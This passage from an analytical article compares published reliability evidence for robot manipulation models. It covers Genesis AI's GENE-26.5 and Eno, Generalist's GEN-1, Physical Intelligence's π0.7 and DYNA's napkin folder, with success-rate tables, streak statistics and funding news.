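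*GEN-1*, Generalist's announcement of its April 2026 model, includes long runs without human intervention, which Genesis AI's release lacks. The robots folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, packed phones more than 100 times, folded boxes and serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times each, and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. In a sixth task, a robot sorted car parts into kits for over an hour.

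The company gives success rates for three of the tasks and compares GEN-1 with its previous model and with a network that had no pre-training.

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

A robot with a true success rate of 99% would fold 200 boxes in a row about 13% of the time, so a company could film such a streak with that robot by trying several times. But the same robot would pack blocks 1,800 times in a row only once in about 70 million attempts. If every repetition was a success, the block-packing robot must be much more reliable than 99%.

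A run "without intervention" may still include mistakes, because a robot can drop a block and pick it up again. The repetitions also share the same bench, lighting and robot. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that each job in a continuous run depends on how the earlier ones left the workspace, so treating the jobs as independent trials leads to too much confidence in the result.

Still, GEN-1 is probably the best outside evidence for Genesis AI's general approach. Generalist pre-trained it on half a million hours of data from people at work, with no robot data, and then gave it about an hour of robot practice for each task. Genesis AI used a similar method and reports a similar amount of practice. GEN-1 shows that this method can make robots very reliable, at least at simple jobs.

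Box folding also allows a rough comparison with the cooking run. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, about as long as the average cooking step. Its failure rate is around 1%, while Zhou's figures imply 5% to 10% for the ordinary cooking steps. At that rate, GEN-1 would fold 20 boxes in a row 82% of the time, far above any estimate for completing the 20-step meal without retries.

But this comparison is unfair to Genesis AI in several ways. Flat boxes are much alike and don't leak. Generalist collected its data with what Ars Technica described as wearable pincers, and moving a pincer is simpler than coordinating 20 finger joints. Generalist also seems to have fine-tuned GEN-1 for each job, whereas Genesis AI used the same weights for seven tasks. Generalist admits that GEN-1 fell short of 99% on some tasks, so its published rates come from the jobs where GEN-1 did best.

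An endurance run by DYNA Robotics shows how far a company can get by simplifying the job further. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, according to Rivière and Denain. They put its speed at about 60% of a person's. That comparison is generous to the robot, which averaged about one napkin every 102 seconds, because it implies that a person needs about a minute to fold one.

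### Tasks the robot has not practised

Genesis AI's robot had practised every task shown in its videos. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robotics company, tested how much performance drops without such practice when it released its π0.7 model in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that success rates often exceeded 90% on tasks in the training data, but were 60% to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

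Such a drop matters more in long tasks. If the success rate per step fell from 95% to 80%, the share of 20-step runs completed without a failure would fall from 36% to about 1%.

All of the robots had grippers with two parallel jaws. They made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes, and one sliced a courgette with a knife attached to a lanyard while the other gripper held the vegetable. This is the closest match to Genesis AI's tomato slicing. GENE-26.5 does more with its knife, turning the handle in its hand and carrying the pieces on the blade, but Ai and colleagues published their scoring rules. The robot earned one point each for picking up the knife correctly, cutting the whole courgette into thin, even slices, and putting the knife back safely.

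Such scores can make a result look better than it is. The peanut butter sandwich was worth nine points, including one for cutting it diagonally all the way through. A robot that did everything else would score 89% but leave the sandwich uncut. The scores are useful for finding where a model struggles, but they aren't success rates.

Ai and colleagues also had ten of their most experienced operators fold a shirt by steering a large pair of industrial arms, which neither the operators nor π0.7 had used to fold shirts before. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 80% of the time. Three attempts per operator would make 30, which can't give exactly 80.6%, so the real count must have been slightly different. The interval for 24 successes in 30 is 63% to 90%, so the model could be noticeably better or worse than the operators. The operators were also working through an awkward machine,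 and any of them could presumably fold a shirt by hand nearly every time.

Some new tasks were too long for π0.7 to manage from one instruction, so a person coached it aloud. To have it cook a sweet potato, for example, the coach told it to open the air fryer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the fryer. The researchers then used the coaching to train a second network to give the instructions, and it did about as well as the coach.

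Shi, one of the researchers, said an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that about half an hour of work on the wording of the instructions raised this to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. A success rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the robot. Genesis AI has not published the instructions for the smoothie, so an outside team with the same robot might get quite different results.

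π0.7 has stronger evidence than GENE-26.5 of coping with new situations. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it correctly followed most of the instructions. They don't state the number of robot trials behind most of their rates, though, and they acknowledge that in such a large dataset it is hard to know which tasks are truly new. GENE-26.5 has the stronger evidence of finger skill. A two-jawed gripper would struggle to hold a pipette and press its plunger at the same time.

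### From a completed task to a useful robot

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson of Robust AI proposed the Humanoid Olympic Games, a list of 15 chores with bronze, silver and gold medals. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter, as Holson discussed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

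One silver-medal challenge is to cook a sunny-side-up egg and plate it. GENE-26.5's cooking run would not meet this challenge because the robot beats its egg. However, cracking an egg with one hand is harder than the challenge requires.

A robot that has "completed" a task may be much less reliable at it than a customer might assume. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on Physical Intelligence's Olympic tasks at about 52%, even though most had up to nine hours of practice data, so a robot can win a medal for a task that it fails nearly half the time. That average is close to Zhou's figure for GENE-26.5's egg crack and knife transfer, and both companies produced impressive videos with success rates around that level.

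The Olympic results also weaken the argument that household robots need humanlike hands. Physical Intelligence's robots have simple grippers and no force sensors, so they judge force by watching how objects bend, such as how bread squashes under a spreading knife. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. Five fingers are more clearly useful for tools made for a human thumb, such as a standard pipette.

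Holson shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six because of the fast results. He didn't shorten it further because a robot that works on one table may fail on another with different lighting. Each step towards more general skill seems to need about ten times as much data. He compared the problem to self-driving cars. Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

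The Epoch AI survey by Rivière and Denain applied a similar distinction to a wider range of jobs. Robots had reached the top grade, "production deployment", for picking mixed items in warehouses. Folding basic laundry was graded "validated in lab". Robots had "significant limits in lab" when connecting cables inside a computer or inserting small objects such as keys or straws.

GENE-26.5 would probably raise some of these grades only a little. Its cooking run goes beyond the fragments on which the survey based cooking's lowest grade, and a generous judge might raise that grade one step. But the survey's task also includes making a sandwich, pasta and a salad, and learning new recipes. For cables, the survey cites humanoids at the battery maker CATL that plug flexible connectors into battery packs, with a claimed 99% reliability at human speed. This is close to the part of harness work that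 Genesis AI's taping video doesn't show.

Rivière and Denain also advise readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless someone has shown it. By that rule, the seven videos establish seven skills, only in the places where Genesis AI filmed them. The survey found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but by Zhou's estimate, his GENE-26.5 robot is less than twice as slow.

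### Comparing like with like

No two of these companies have tested their robots on the same task under the same conditions, so ranking them by success rate would be misleading. The table lists the main differences.

| Robot or model | Hands | Tasks | Evidence of repetition | Success rate | Main problem with comparing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENE-26.5 | Five-fingered | Cooking, pipetting, cables and four others | One video per task | About 90% to 95% on most cooking steps, 50% to 60% on two | Long, delicate tasks, and the rates cover only cooking |
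| GEN-1 | Pincers used for the training data | Six simple jobs | From 86 to over 1,800 in a row on five jobs | 99% on three | Short jobs with similar objects |
| π0.7 | Two-jawed grippers | Laundry, espresso, kitchen work | Repeated tests, with few published counts | Often over 90% on familiar tasks, 60% to 80% on new ones | Many results are partial scores |
| Physical Intelligence's Olympic entries | Two-jawed grippers | 11 household chores | Demonstrations with measured rates | About 52% on average | Holson chose the chores to be hard for robots |
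| DYNA-1 | Not stated in the survey | Folding napkins | Over 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% | One uniform object |

Based on the published evidence, GENE-26.5 has the most varied finger skills of the group, GEN-1 and DYNA-1 are the most reliable, and π0.7 handles unfamiliar situations best. GENE-26.5 might also do well on GEN-1's boxes or in π0.7's kitchens, but Genesis AI would have to run those tests to find out. The comparison is already somewhat out of date, because since April Generalist has adapted GEN-1 to many other kinds of hand and released its successor, GEN-1.5.

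### Eno, new money and the first customers

Genesis AI introduced its own robot, Eno, on June 16, 2026. It has two arms on a rotating wheeled base, and no head. Zhou said he saw no need for a head because the robot's "brain" is elsewhere. Popa described Eno as a challenge to companies such as Figure AI and Boston Dynamics, which are building humanoids. Holson also prefers wheels for safety, since a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power.

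Genesis AI was running small customer tests by mid-November, ahead of the wider launch it expects in 2027, and LG CNS is also due to try Eno. These trials could reveal much more than the videos did, because the customer loses time when a robot fails in a factory, even if nobody films the failure.

On November 17, Genesis AI announced its $500 million funding round, which valued the company at $3.5 billion, according to *Genesis AI* (Colinmaire, 2026). Khosla Ventures, Eclipse and Premji Invest led the round, and the investors included the venture arms of Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Ericsson, Dina reported. Investors may have seen unpublished test results, but a valuation mostly reflects what they expect the robot to do in future and can't substitute for a success rate.

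Some of the money will pay for more training data. Dina reports that over 100 workers around the world now wear the company's gloves and head-mounted cameras. If 100 of them each recorded 1,500 hours a year, they would add 150,000 hours a year. In May, the company had 200,000 hours from all sources. Much of the new data would include touch.

Genesis AI appears not to have published success rates for Eno yet, or updated those for the filmed tasks. It intends to start in factories and warehouses, where the standard is already high. Rivière and Denain set a threshold of 99% for warehouse picking, and roboticists told them that robots already exceed it in some warehouses. If Eno made 300 picks an hour, someone would have to sort out 15 failures an hour at a 95% success rate, and three at 99%. A customer could check this quickly, since one hour without a failure would be good evidence that Eno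 had reached 99%, at least in that warehouse.
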